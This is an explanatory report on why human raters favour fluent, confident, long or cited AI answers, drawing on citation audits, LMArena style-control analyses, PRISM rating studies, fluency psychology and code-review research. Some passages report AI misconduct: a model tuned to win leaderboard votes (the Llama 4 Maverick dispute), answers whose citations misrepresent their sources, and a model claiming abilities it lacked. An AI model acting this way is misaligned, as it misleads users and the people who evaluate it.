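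GPT-4 may have won because its answers were better, more fluent, or both. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that fluency and persuasiveness played a part, but they did not test this by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. They report that GPT-4 had a higher overall score in every field, but that score includes the experts' preference, so it is not independent evidence that the preference was justified.

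The experts also found false assumptions in about 40% of the technology and economics questions. A rater who shares the assumption may consider an answer complete even though it never corrects the mistake. OpenAI had noticed that WebGPT usually accepted whatever a question assumed.

### Citations that do not support the claim

When raters can't judge a claim themselves, a citation may persuade them that someone reliable has already checked it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested whether citations support the claims attached to them in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, which respond to queries in prose with links to web pages. Liu and colleagues sent each system 1,450 queries in early 2023 and had 34 people evaluate the answers.

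The evaluation used two measures, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences making factual claims that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of its sentence counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but all of its citations together do.

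One query was about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer claimed that Webb had captured "the first direct image of an exoplanet" (a planet outside our solar system), as well as the Pillars of Creation, a region where stars form. It cited two pages for this sentence. The first was a NASA article, headlined "NASA's Webb Confirms Its First Exoplanet", about researchers using Webb to confirm that a planet exists, which doesn't require taking a picture of it. This was the first exoplanet confirmed with Webb, but astronomers had already photographed one in 2004. The second page, from CNN, supported only the part about the Pillars of Creation.

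A rater who glances at the first link will see NASA, Webb, "first" and "exoplanet", all of which seem to match the claim. To spot the error, the rater has to notice that the link says "confirms" and "its first", while the claim says "direct image" and "the first".

Of the answer's two other sentences, one described what Webb is designed to do and had no citation. The other described plans to study objects from outside the solar system, and its citation fully supported it. So one of the three sentences had full support, giving a recall of 33%. Only one of the three citations counted as support, so precision was also 33%.

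On average across the four search engines, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Raters generally found the answers fluent and useful, but they could not safely treat a citation as proof. These figures are not error rates, because a sentence without proper support may still be true.

Liu and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and how useful people found the answers, so answers with less accurate citations tended to seem more useful. They suggest this happened because some search engines copied from the pages they cited. Copied text matches its source but may not answer the question. If they are right, people had good reason to find these answers less useful, and the correlation doesn't show that bad citations persuaded them. The audit also covered only four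 search engines, so one or two that copied heavily could account for much of the correlation. Still, a developer who trained a model on usefulness ratings alone could reward less accurate citations.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, looked at the same problem in newer models and with people who had asked the questions themselves. Over seven weeks in 2025, they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models with web search from visitors to Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena. They analysed them with the formula that reward models use, adding a term for features of the answers:

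P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + βd)))

Here, s is the difference between the two models' general scores, and d is the difference in a feature, such as the number of citations, on a standardised scale. A positive β means users tended to choose the answer with more of that feature. β was 0.209 for the number of citations. It was 0.334 for length overall, but 0.156 for length on simple factual questions.

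For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to. The β was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a lead of one unit in either kind gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning. Irrelevant citations included pages only loosely related to the claim and pages the model had subtly misrepresented, much like the NASA article. The number of contradicting citations had no clear effect, but they may have been too rare for the analysis to detect one.

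Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users, but they note that their evidence is only correlational. Answers with more citations may also be more thorough. If the language model wrongly classed some good citations as irrelevant, the two values of β would be closer than they should be. The experiment by Li and Aral described earlier provides stronger evidence of cause, since it assigned links at random and found that faulty links raised trust as much as valid ones.

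After accounting for the number of citations, users were also slightly less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to choose those that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or unsuitable for recent events. In one case, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information. Users may therefore notice whether a source suits their question even when they miss that it doesn't support a particular claim.

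## Do people who compare chatbots in open use reward style over accuracy?

The Search Arena votes came from one part of LMArena, now called Arena. In ordinary conversations there, voters favour longer answers and, much less strongly, answers with more formatting or a warmer tone. The votes don't show which answers were correct, so it is harder to tell whether this preference comes at the expense of accuracy.

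### How votes become a ranking

Each comparison of answers from two unnamed models is called a "battle". Arena ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models use, except that each score s belongs to a model instead of a single answer. Arena picks the scores that best predict all the votes. The formula can also compare models that were never paired. If A beats B in 64% of their battles, and B beats C in 64% of theirs, each lead is about 0.575 points. A therefore leads C by 1.15 points and should win 76% of the time. As with rewards, one point equals about 174 Elo points.

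If voters like long answers, a model that writes at length will score higher, whether or not the extra text is good.

### Holding style constant

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate style from content. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high. It added four terms of the kind that the Search Arena analysis later used:

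P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄)))

Without the β terms, this is the ordinary formula. The four values of d are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each β weights one difference. The computer estimates these weights and the models' scores together from the votes.

LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total for both answers:

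d = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

LMSYS measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and divided the difference between two answers' lengths by their total length. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the results so that the weights for different features would be comparable.

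An invented example shows how a lead shrinks when length is the only feature considered. Suppose people compare models A and B 1,000 times, and one answer is always longer than the other by one unit of rescaled length.

| | Battles | A wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| All battles | 1,000 | 576 | 57.6% |

The ordinary formula uses only the last row and gives A a lead of 0.31, or 53 Elo points. The adjusted formula fits the first two rows separately. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of 0.41, and 48% to a deficit of 0.08. Half the difference between them, 0.24, is the weight of length. Their average, 0.16, is A's lead when the answers are equally long. This equals 28 Elo points, down from 53, and gives A an expected win rate of 54% against B.

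The calculation works only because B's answer was sometimes longer. If A's answer had always been longer by the same amount, we could not have told from these votes whether people preferred A or preferred longer answers. On the real site, battles among many other models help distinguish the two.

### How much style counts

LMSYS published its weights for style features in August 2024. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported new weights after adding terms for emoji and tone.

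| Feature | 2024, all four features | 2024, layout only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

With everything else equal, a one-unit lead in length gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, while the same lead in lists gives it less than 51%. Lists look more important when the formula leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more of them. So these votes provide little evidence that bullet points and bold type decide many comparisons by themselves.

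The adjustment still changed some models' ranks considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. Ranks can exaggerate such changes, since many models had nearly equal scores.

For the 2025 analysis, LMArena had a language model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that comparison doesn't control for other differences. The very positive answers may have been longer or come from better models. In the full formula, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, and the number of emoji had almost no effect.

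### What the adjustment cannot do

Like the ordinary formula, the adjusted one has no term for truth, so votes won with invented statistics still raise a model's score.

The adjustment can also remove a lead that a model deserved. Suppose A's longer answers in the example showed their working and therefore reached the right result more often. The votes could be the same, and the formula would still remove almost half of A's lead. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, also using the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and layout, which would show whether these features themselves affect votes.

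An error can also be mistaken for a problem of style. LMArena's example of a negative tone is an answer to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter might well reject this answer because it is wrong, but the formula cannot record that reason. If such answers were common, the formula would attribute some of the votes against them to a dislike of negative tone.

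Style-adjusted scores estimate which model people would prefer if the answers were alike in the features the analysts chose to adjust for. They don't measure whether a model is accurate.

### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta reached second place on LMArena with a model aimed at winning votes. The model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the Maverick model Meta had just released to the public, but the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style they had seen on the site.

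LMArena released more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons involving Meta's experimental model, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the public version, and AI News reported that it did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

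heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta had called the model experimental and that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top, and that the public version had no such tuning (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down a ranking in which the public model had done poorly, but his account fits the two results.

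The episode is good evidence that tuning for votes can change a model's rank. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because nobody published error counts for the experimental and public versions, and the experimental one may have been more accurate, less accurate or about the same. Its rank fell when LMArena adjusted its formula for style and tone, which suggests that presentation accounted for some of its success.

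LMArena objected to how Meta described the model, not to tuning for preference as such. LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That view is reasonable when people can recognise what is good for them, as they often can with a recipe or a birthday poem, but much less so for a medical claim they can't check.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised a wider practice, in which developers privately tested several versions of a model and disclosed only some of the scores. This can inflate a published score through luck alone. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score is typically off by 10 Elo points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 15 points better than it is. LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that every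 developer may test multiple versions.

### The site's practice in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still grants that permission. But a developer who wants a score published before a model's release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. A score from anonymous testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model.

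These rules address the confusion over Maverick, and the new votes should correct a score that was high by luck. But the rules don't stop a developer from choosing the version whose style voters like best, since the released model will have that style too.

Arena still uses style control, but not on its search leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned that leaderboard to the ordinary formula in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently and it wanted to study how. A model's score there therefore still includes any advantage from length or from citations that don't support the answer.

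In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into battles partway through, and found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The case for removing the left-side bias is stronger than the case for removing the effect of length, because an answer's position on the screen can't make it more useful.

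Arena has begun to measure what users do as well as how they vote. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files, try again or express disapproval. These signals may catch failures that become obvious in use, but a user who downloads a report without noticing a false figure will still look satisfied.

### What people say they want

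Voters might reward style because they don't care much about accuracy, or because they care but can't tell which answers are accurate. Two 2026 studies that bear on this question use PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants were 1,500 crowd workers, born in 75 countries, who described what they wanted from AI and then talked to several models. They chose their own questions, though the researchers asked for some conversations about values or controversial topics. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

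Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. The most common request was for truthfulness, from 729 people (49%), followed by a helpful and friendly manner (23%). Nobody had prompted the participants to mention truth, so the other 51% may also have cared about it but taken it for granted. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted facts they thought others were suppressing.

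Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what people said they valued in chatbot answers with the ratings they later gave. Their analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just behind helpfulness at 89.6. The survey did not cover length or formatting.

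Of the twelve text features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. They compared answers to the same message and accounted for which model wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer (a measure of the typical spread among such answers) scored 5.6 points higher. Similarity to the user's message was linked to a rise of 3.7 points, lists and headings to a rise of 1.9, and language typical of refusals to a drop of 2.1. These effects are modest. The best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, and all the measured features, together with the model and the order of display, explained only about a quarter of the variation.

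Longer answers also seemed more factual and informative to the people who chose them. The link was weak, but no other feature had a stronger one. The reasons participants gave for their choices matched their impressions of the answers much more closely than the answers' measurable features. So people who say they chose an answer for its facts may be honestly reporting their impression without realising that length contributed to it.

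Chen and colleagues measured "factual and informative" content by counting numbers and capitalised words such as names, without checking whether any answer was true. A made-up statistic counted as much as a real one, so the study can't show that people gave up accuracy for length.

In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. The true figures are probably higher, because the method missed most indirect requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, so at least part of the preference for length was deliberate. The median answer was 57 words, which is short by current standards, so many readers would have had good reason to want more. The preference for length may not hold for the much longer answers of newer models.

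### Choosing the answer with the most mistakes

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. They found only 12 answers that made factual claims, because most people had asked for recommendations, emotional support or opinions on morals and politics. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Two users chose the answer with the most mistakes.

Most of the errors were plausible. Some numbers were slightly off, and some book titles were made up but credited to real authors. Two mistakes concerned health, including an underestimate of how many women in the US die from pregnancy. A few false statistics had also appeared in reputable sources, so even a user who looked them up might have accepted them.

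Two cases show that people sometimes choose the least accurate answer in ordinary conversations, but not how often. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many of the other users had a more accurate answer to choose from. They also don't describe the style of the two chosen answers, which users may have preferred for their tone, their length or some useful content unrelated to the errors. The researchers spent at most 30 minutes fact-checking each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they found no reputable source in that time, so they may have counted some true claims as errors.

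Few of the answers contain factual claims, and if most conversations have nothing to verify, most votes can't reward accuracy, however careful the voters are. Style may then decide the result because it is one of the few differences left. A ranking built from such votes could be a fair guide to which model people like talking to without showing much about which one gets facts right.

Two further conversations contained a different kind of falsehood, in which the model claimed it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to do so. Raters can't tell from the opening answer whether such a claim is true, and PRISM participants judged only opening answers when they compared models.

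### Voters who know the subject

One user in the sample, an expert on Italian comics, challenged the model until it made something up, and recognised the invention. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda. A voting site would count their votes equally, even though the first user could judge the answer from knowledge and the second judged it by whether it fitted an existing belief.

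Neither study compares knowledgeable raters with others on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues looked at how well people's stated priorities matched their ratings, and found no detectable difference between those who were more and less familiar with language models. But people who are familiar with language models may still know little about the subjects they ask about, such as law or medicine.

Arena's rankings also don't separate votes by the voter's expertise. Since November 2025, Arena has had an "Expert" leaderboard, based on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, as well as separate rankings for fields such as medicine and law. All of these categories are based on the prompt, so a cardiologist testing a model and a worried patient copying a line from a test report could both type one that counts as expert. Arena also discards votes from users with statistically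 abnormal voting patterns, which should remove people who click at random but would not remove careful voters who sincerely prefer the wrong answer.

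## Why do confident and fluent answers seem true?

A careful voter may sincerely prefer a wrong answer for any of four reasons. Checking takes effort, so people judge by what they can see at a glance. Text that is easy to read feels true. A confident tone suggests that the writer knows the subject. And a good first impression can improve the reader's opinion of qualities they haven't examined. Several of these can operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments with short statements or human advisers rather than model answers.

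### The cost of checking

Hosking and colleagues expected crowd workers to judge by fluency and vocabulary because facts take more work to check. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested who would pay to check. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser suggested a weight for each photo. Some advisers sounded sure and others unsure, and each was either right about all five photos or wrong about all five. Participants could earn up to two lottery tickets per photo for accurate estimates, with a prize of $100.

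One group could give up a ticket to learn how close the adviser had come on the next photo, but did so only 22% of the time. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% gave up a ticket at least once, compared with 35% of those with a sure adviser, although both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. So a confident tone can also discourage checking. People who never checked moved their estimates, on average, 83% of the way towards a sure adviser's advice and 42% of the way towards an unsure adviser's. Among those who did check, the figures were 67% and 68%. However, people chose whether to check, so those who did may have differed from the start from those who didn't.

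A crowd worker who earns a fixed fee per task faces a similar choice, because every minute of searching lowers the hourly wage. But a longer time limit helps only if something prompts the rater to use it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw a model's answers without sources or explanations agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers, about 53 seconds compared with 63 for the right ones. The researchers attribute this result to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong. The wrong answers probably matched what participants already believed, which would make an error persuasive regardless of its style.

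### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease a person feels when taking in information "processing fluency". In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in colours that were easy to read, such as dark blue or red, and others were in paler colours. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones more often.

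The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to take in, has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues put at 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment in which participants learned that everything one speaker said was false. Later they still judged that speaker's statements true more often than statements they had never heard. People also find the rhyming "Birds of a feather flock together" more convincing than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, note that readable handwriting, clear sound and familiar accents also make information easier to process.

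Chatbots write clearly and in familiar phrases, so their answers should also seem truer. That is an inference, because these experiments changed colours, sounds or single sentences rather than the style of a long answer. Two findings suggest that the effect on raters could be weaker. First, ease of reading affects judgments most when it is unexpected, for example after a run of harder statements, and a rater who reads polished answers all day sees few harder ones for comparison. Second, people can learn to associate easy reading with falsehood. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants judged the harder statements true more often after a training session in which all the easy-to-read ones were false. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found this reversal harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour.

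*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rater's situation. Its 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fluency misled the readers. But people may also fail to recognise a fabrication because they don't know the subject, and separating the two explanations would require clumsily written versions of the same texts.

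### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser's confidence roughly matched his record, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's early announcement of the work, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Students also thought he knew more. In the third experiment, confidence affected how many correct predictions they believed an adviser had made. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption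 that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Human advisers seem to know that confidence makes advice more believable. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some advisers deliberately overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit.

Confident advisers can lose their advantage once people learn they were wrong. Sah and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Tenney and colleagues in which an exposed error damaged a confident eyewitness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants who received no information about the adviser's record moved their estimates 93% of the way towards the advice when the adviser was sure and 60% when the adviser was unsure, and it made no difference whether the advice was right. When participants learned after each photo how close the adviser had come, how far they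 followed the advice depended on accuracy, and confidence no longer had a clear effect. These participants rated advisers who were sure and wrong as the least credible, at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for those who were unsure and wrong.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively can see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one, perhaps because they recognise that some outcomes are hard to predict.

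### First impressions and the Dr. Fox lecture

The halo effect is the tendency of an overall impression to influence judgments of separate qualities. The clearest sign of it among raters of model answers is that a bad first impression led them to report more factual errors. The ratings in the weight-guessing research fit the same pattern. In the first of its two studies, participants rated their adviser on six statements, including "I liked my advisor" and "My advisor was competent", and a single underlying factor accounted for about 74% of the variation in their replies. However, people have good reason to like a competent adviser, so correlated ratings don't prove that one judgment distorted another.

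A famous lecture experiment seems to show a strong halo effect. According to Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* (1977), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly wanted to test in 1973 whether an impressive lecturer could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something from meaningless content. They hired an actor, called him Dr. Myron L. Fox and falsely presented him as an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He based his talk on a *Scientific American* article, according to the magazine *Significance*.

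Armstrong (1980) describes a one-hour talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", which consisted of invented words, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. Three audiences, 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators in all, heard the talk and had half an hour for discussion. In a questionnaire afterwards, they described it as clear and stimulating, and nobody had realised that it was nonsense.

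The experiment proves less than its fame suggests. Every audience heard the same talk, with no dull or sensible version for comparison. Walker points out that over 90% said the lecture had stimulated their thinking, but the questionnaire had no question about whether they had understood it. A person can truthfully say that a confusing talk made them think. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and rejected the claim that the lecture had seduced people into believing they had learned something significant.

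A follow-up experiment, whose abstract Discover reprints, included comparisons that the original lacked. It varied how expressive the lecturer was and how much content the lecture contained, and 207 students then took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When it was lively, their ratings no longer reflected the amount of content, although their test scores still did. This is closer to the problem with preference labels, because with an attractive style, a real difference in substance didn't show in the ratings. But students also scored higher after the lively lectures, so the style they liked helped them learn.

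### When style is a reasonable guide

Judging an answer by its style is sensible when people who know more also write or speak differently. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) studied pairs of people who worked together to identify a target, such as a face, for money. Only one member of each pair had strong information about the target. Both wanted the right answer, so neither had a reason to bluff. The first experiment supported the idea that knowing the answer makes people confident and that their confidence persuades the other person.

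Polish used to carry similar information. Zhang and colleagues argue that articulate prose once took education and editing, which made it an imperfect sign of competence, and that language models have made it almost free. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds of correct, given polish = odds of correct before × P(polish if correct) / P(polish if wrong)

Suppose people write 100 answers, half of them correct, and polish 30 of the correct ones but only 10 of the wrong ones. A reader who trusts the polished answers will be right three times out of four. If a model writes 100 answers, half of them correct, and polishes them all, the same reader will be right only half the time.

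| | Polished and correct | Polished and wrong | Chance that a polished answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Written by the model | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Polish is now unrelated to correctness, so the probability should stay at 50%. A rater who still treats polish as a sign of correctness will give each of the model's answers a 75% chance of being correct, which is 25 points too high. Polish isn't a reason for suspicion either, because if the model were right 90% of the time, a polished answer would still have a 90% chance of being correct.

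Reber and Unkelbach defend the use of fluency even where it is no more common in true statements than in false ones. They consider statements that people find easy to process because they have met them before, and assume that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy. If t is the share of these statements that are true, and j is the share that a person accepts, then

P(right judgment) = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

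In one experiment, students accepted about 60% of repeated statements. If 90% of such statements are true, someone who accepts 60% of them at random will be right 58% of the time, which is better than guessing. This advantage depends on most statements being true. If half are true, the person will be right 50% of the time whatever share they accept, and if 30% are true, accepting 60% makes them right 46% of the time. A habit that works for encyclopedias can therefore fail on questions that a model usually gets wrong.

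### Telling the explanations apart

If raters accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes effort, they should accept fewer when they have more time or earn more for being right, provided they can look things up. If they mistake confidence for knowledge, feedback on their errors should correct this. But feedback could also weaken the effect of easy reading, since people can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. An improvement after feedback would therefore not show whether confidence or ease of reading had misled the raters. To test the effect of first impressions, researchers could move the same bad sentence from the beginning of an answer to the end and see whether raters report different errors in the rest of the answer.

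Experiments with model answers have tried payment and feedback, but none of those described here randomly gave some raters more time than others. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each of eight answers they judged correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants still accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Payment didn't stop explanations from influencing people, but everyone was offered the same amount, so the result doesn't show whether payment helped. The weight-guessing experiment has the same limitation, because all its participants had a chance at the prize.

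*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of feedback. Undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for a wrong one with others. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched to its answer.

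| Student's view before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make students noticeably more careful. The two "unsure" rows come from separate experiments, but the other two are from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random. Still, in the first conversation of the first two experiments, about a question they felt sure of, students switched answers more often when the model argued for the right answer (84%) than when it argued for the wrong one (57%).

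These results fit the idea that people presume an adviser is reliable until they see it fail. They don't show that confident wording creates this presumption, because Jones and colleagues did not vary how confident the wording was. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line message naming an answer, and feedback affected them similarly. With feedback, 25% followed the message if earlier messages had been right, and 6% if they had been wrong. So students could learn whether to follow a source even when it gave no arguments. Conversations persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for single lines, but conversations supplied reasons as well as fluent prose, so fluency alone may not explain the difference.

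A time limit alone is unlikely to explain the students' mistakes. In the first experiment, they could talk for five minutes but stopped after 1.2 minutes on average. They were told not to consult outside sources, so more time would have given them more of the model's arguments rather than a way to check them.

Feedback showing that the model had been right also made its one false answer more convincing. Students who had seen the model proved right four times gave up a correct answer in 67% of cases, even though they had been about 95% sure of it. Among students who had the same four conversations without feedback, 38% did. This matters for raters because they come to trust a model that is usually right in the same way.

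## How often do programmers miss bugs in code written by a model?

Programmers can often check a model's answer by running the code, whereas the students who argued with GPT-4.5 had no way to check its claims during the conversation. This makes code a useful test of human judgment. A program that fails its tests is wrong however well it reads, so researchers can often get gold labels by running tests instead of asking a panel of experts. If raters who can also run the code still miss errors, the cause must be something other than having no way to check.

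### Why running the code is not enough

A program can pass several sensible tests and still be wrong. One example starts from a question that Neil Perry and colleagues wrote for a study of whether people write less secure code with AI assistants. It asks for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called "/safedir". OpenAI researchers put the question to GPT-4 and printed the answer in a paper on code review, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. In shortened form, the answer works like this:

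```python
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("not allowed")
    return open(full)
```

The second line turns the request into a full address and resolves any "..", which means "go up one folder". The third line rejects any address that does not start with "/safedir".

| Requested file | Should it open? | Does the function allow it? |
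|---|---|---|
| /safedir/report.txt | Yes | Yes |
| /etc/passwd | No | No |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | No | No |
| /safedir-private/salaries.txt | No | Yes |

The third test might convince a careful reviewer that the function is safe, because it uses a well-known trick for escaping from a folder. The fourth request gets through because "/safedir-private" begins with "/safedir", even though it is a different folder.

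CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise answers, pointed out this flaw and a second one, which is that a link inside the safe folder can lead to a file outside it. The critique suggested using a function that compares whole folder names "or a more robust method". That function would fix the first flaw but not the second, because it also checks only the address and not where a link leads. Someone who accepted the first suggestion would still have an insecure program.

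Extra tests help only if one of them uses an input that triggers the bug. If a bug affects one input in 100, ten tests with randomly chosen inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. So reviewers also have to read the code and think of inputs that might break it, which is much closer to checking an essay.

Programmers have long reviewed code that other people wrote. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which greater participation in code review was associated with fewer defects after release. However, a smaller proportion of the comments on larger changes were useful. So review seems to help, but less so when there is more to read. These studies can't measure the share of bugs that reviewers miss, because a project's records contain only the bugs that someone eventually found.

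### Twelve programmers and ChatGPT's answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied answers that mix code with explanation. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Two of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other web pages, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

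Only 28% of the wrong answers contained faulty code. More often ChatGPT misunderstood the question (54%) or stated something false (36%), such as claiming that a particular function solves a problem when it doesn't. Some answers had more than one kind of error. One user asked how to use C++'s "public" and "private" settings, which control what other parts of a program can access. ChatGPT instead explained the benefits of hiding a program's inner workings, a mistake that running code would not expose.

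The faulty code usually looked like real code. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were misused or invented functions, and 2% were wrong syntax, which typically stops a program straight away.

The researchers then asked 12 people to judge some of these answers. The participants were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer, with three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in random order and in the same format, rated both and said which they preferred. The researchers chose eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants could run the code, search the web and skip unfamiliar topics, but they could not open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

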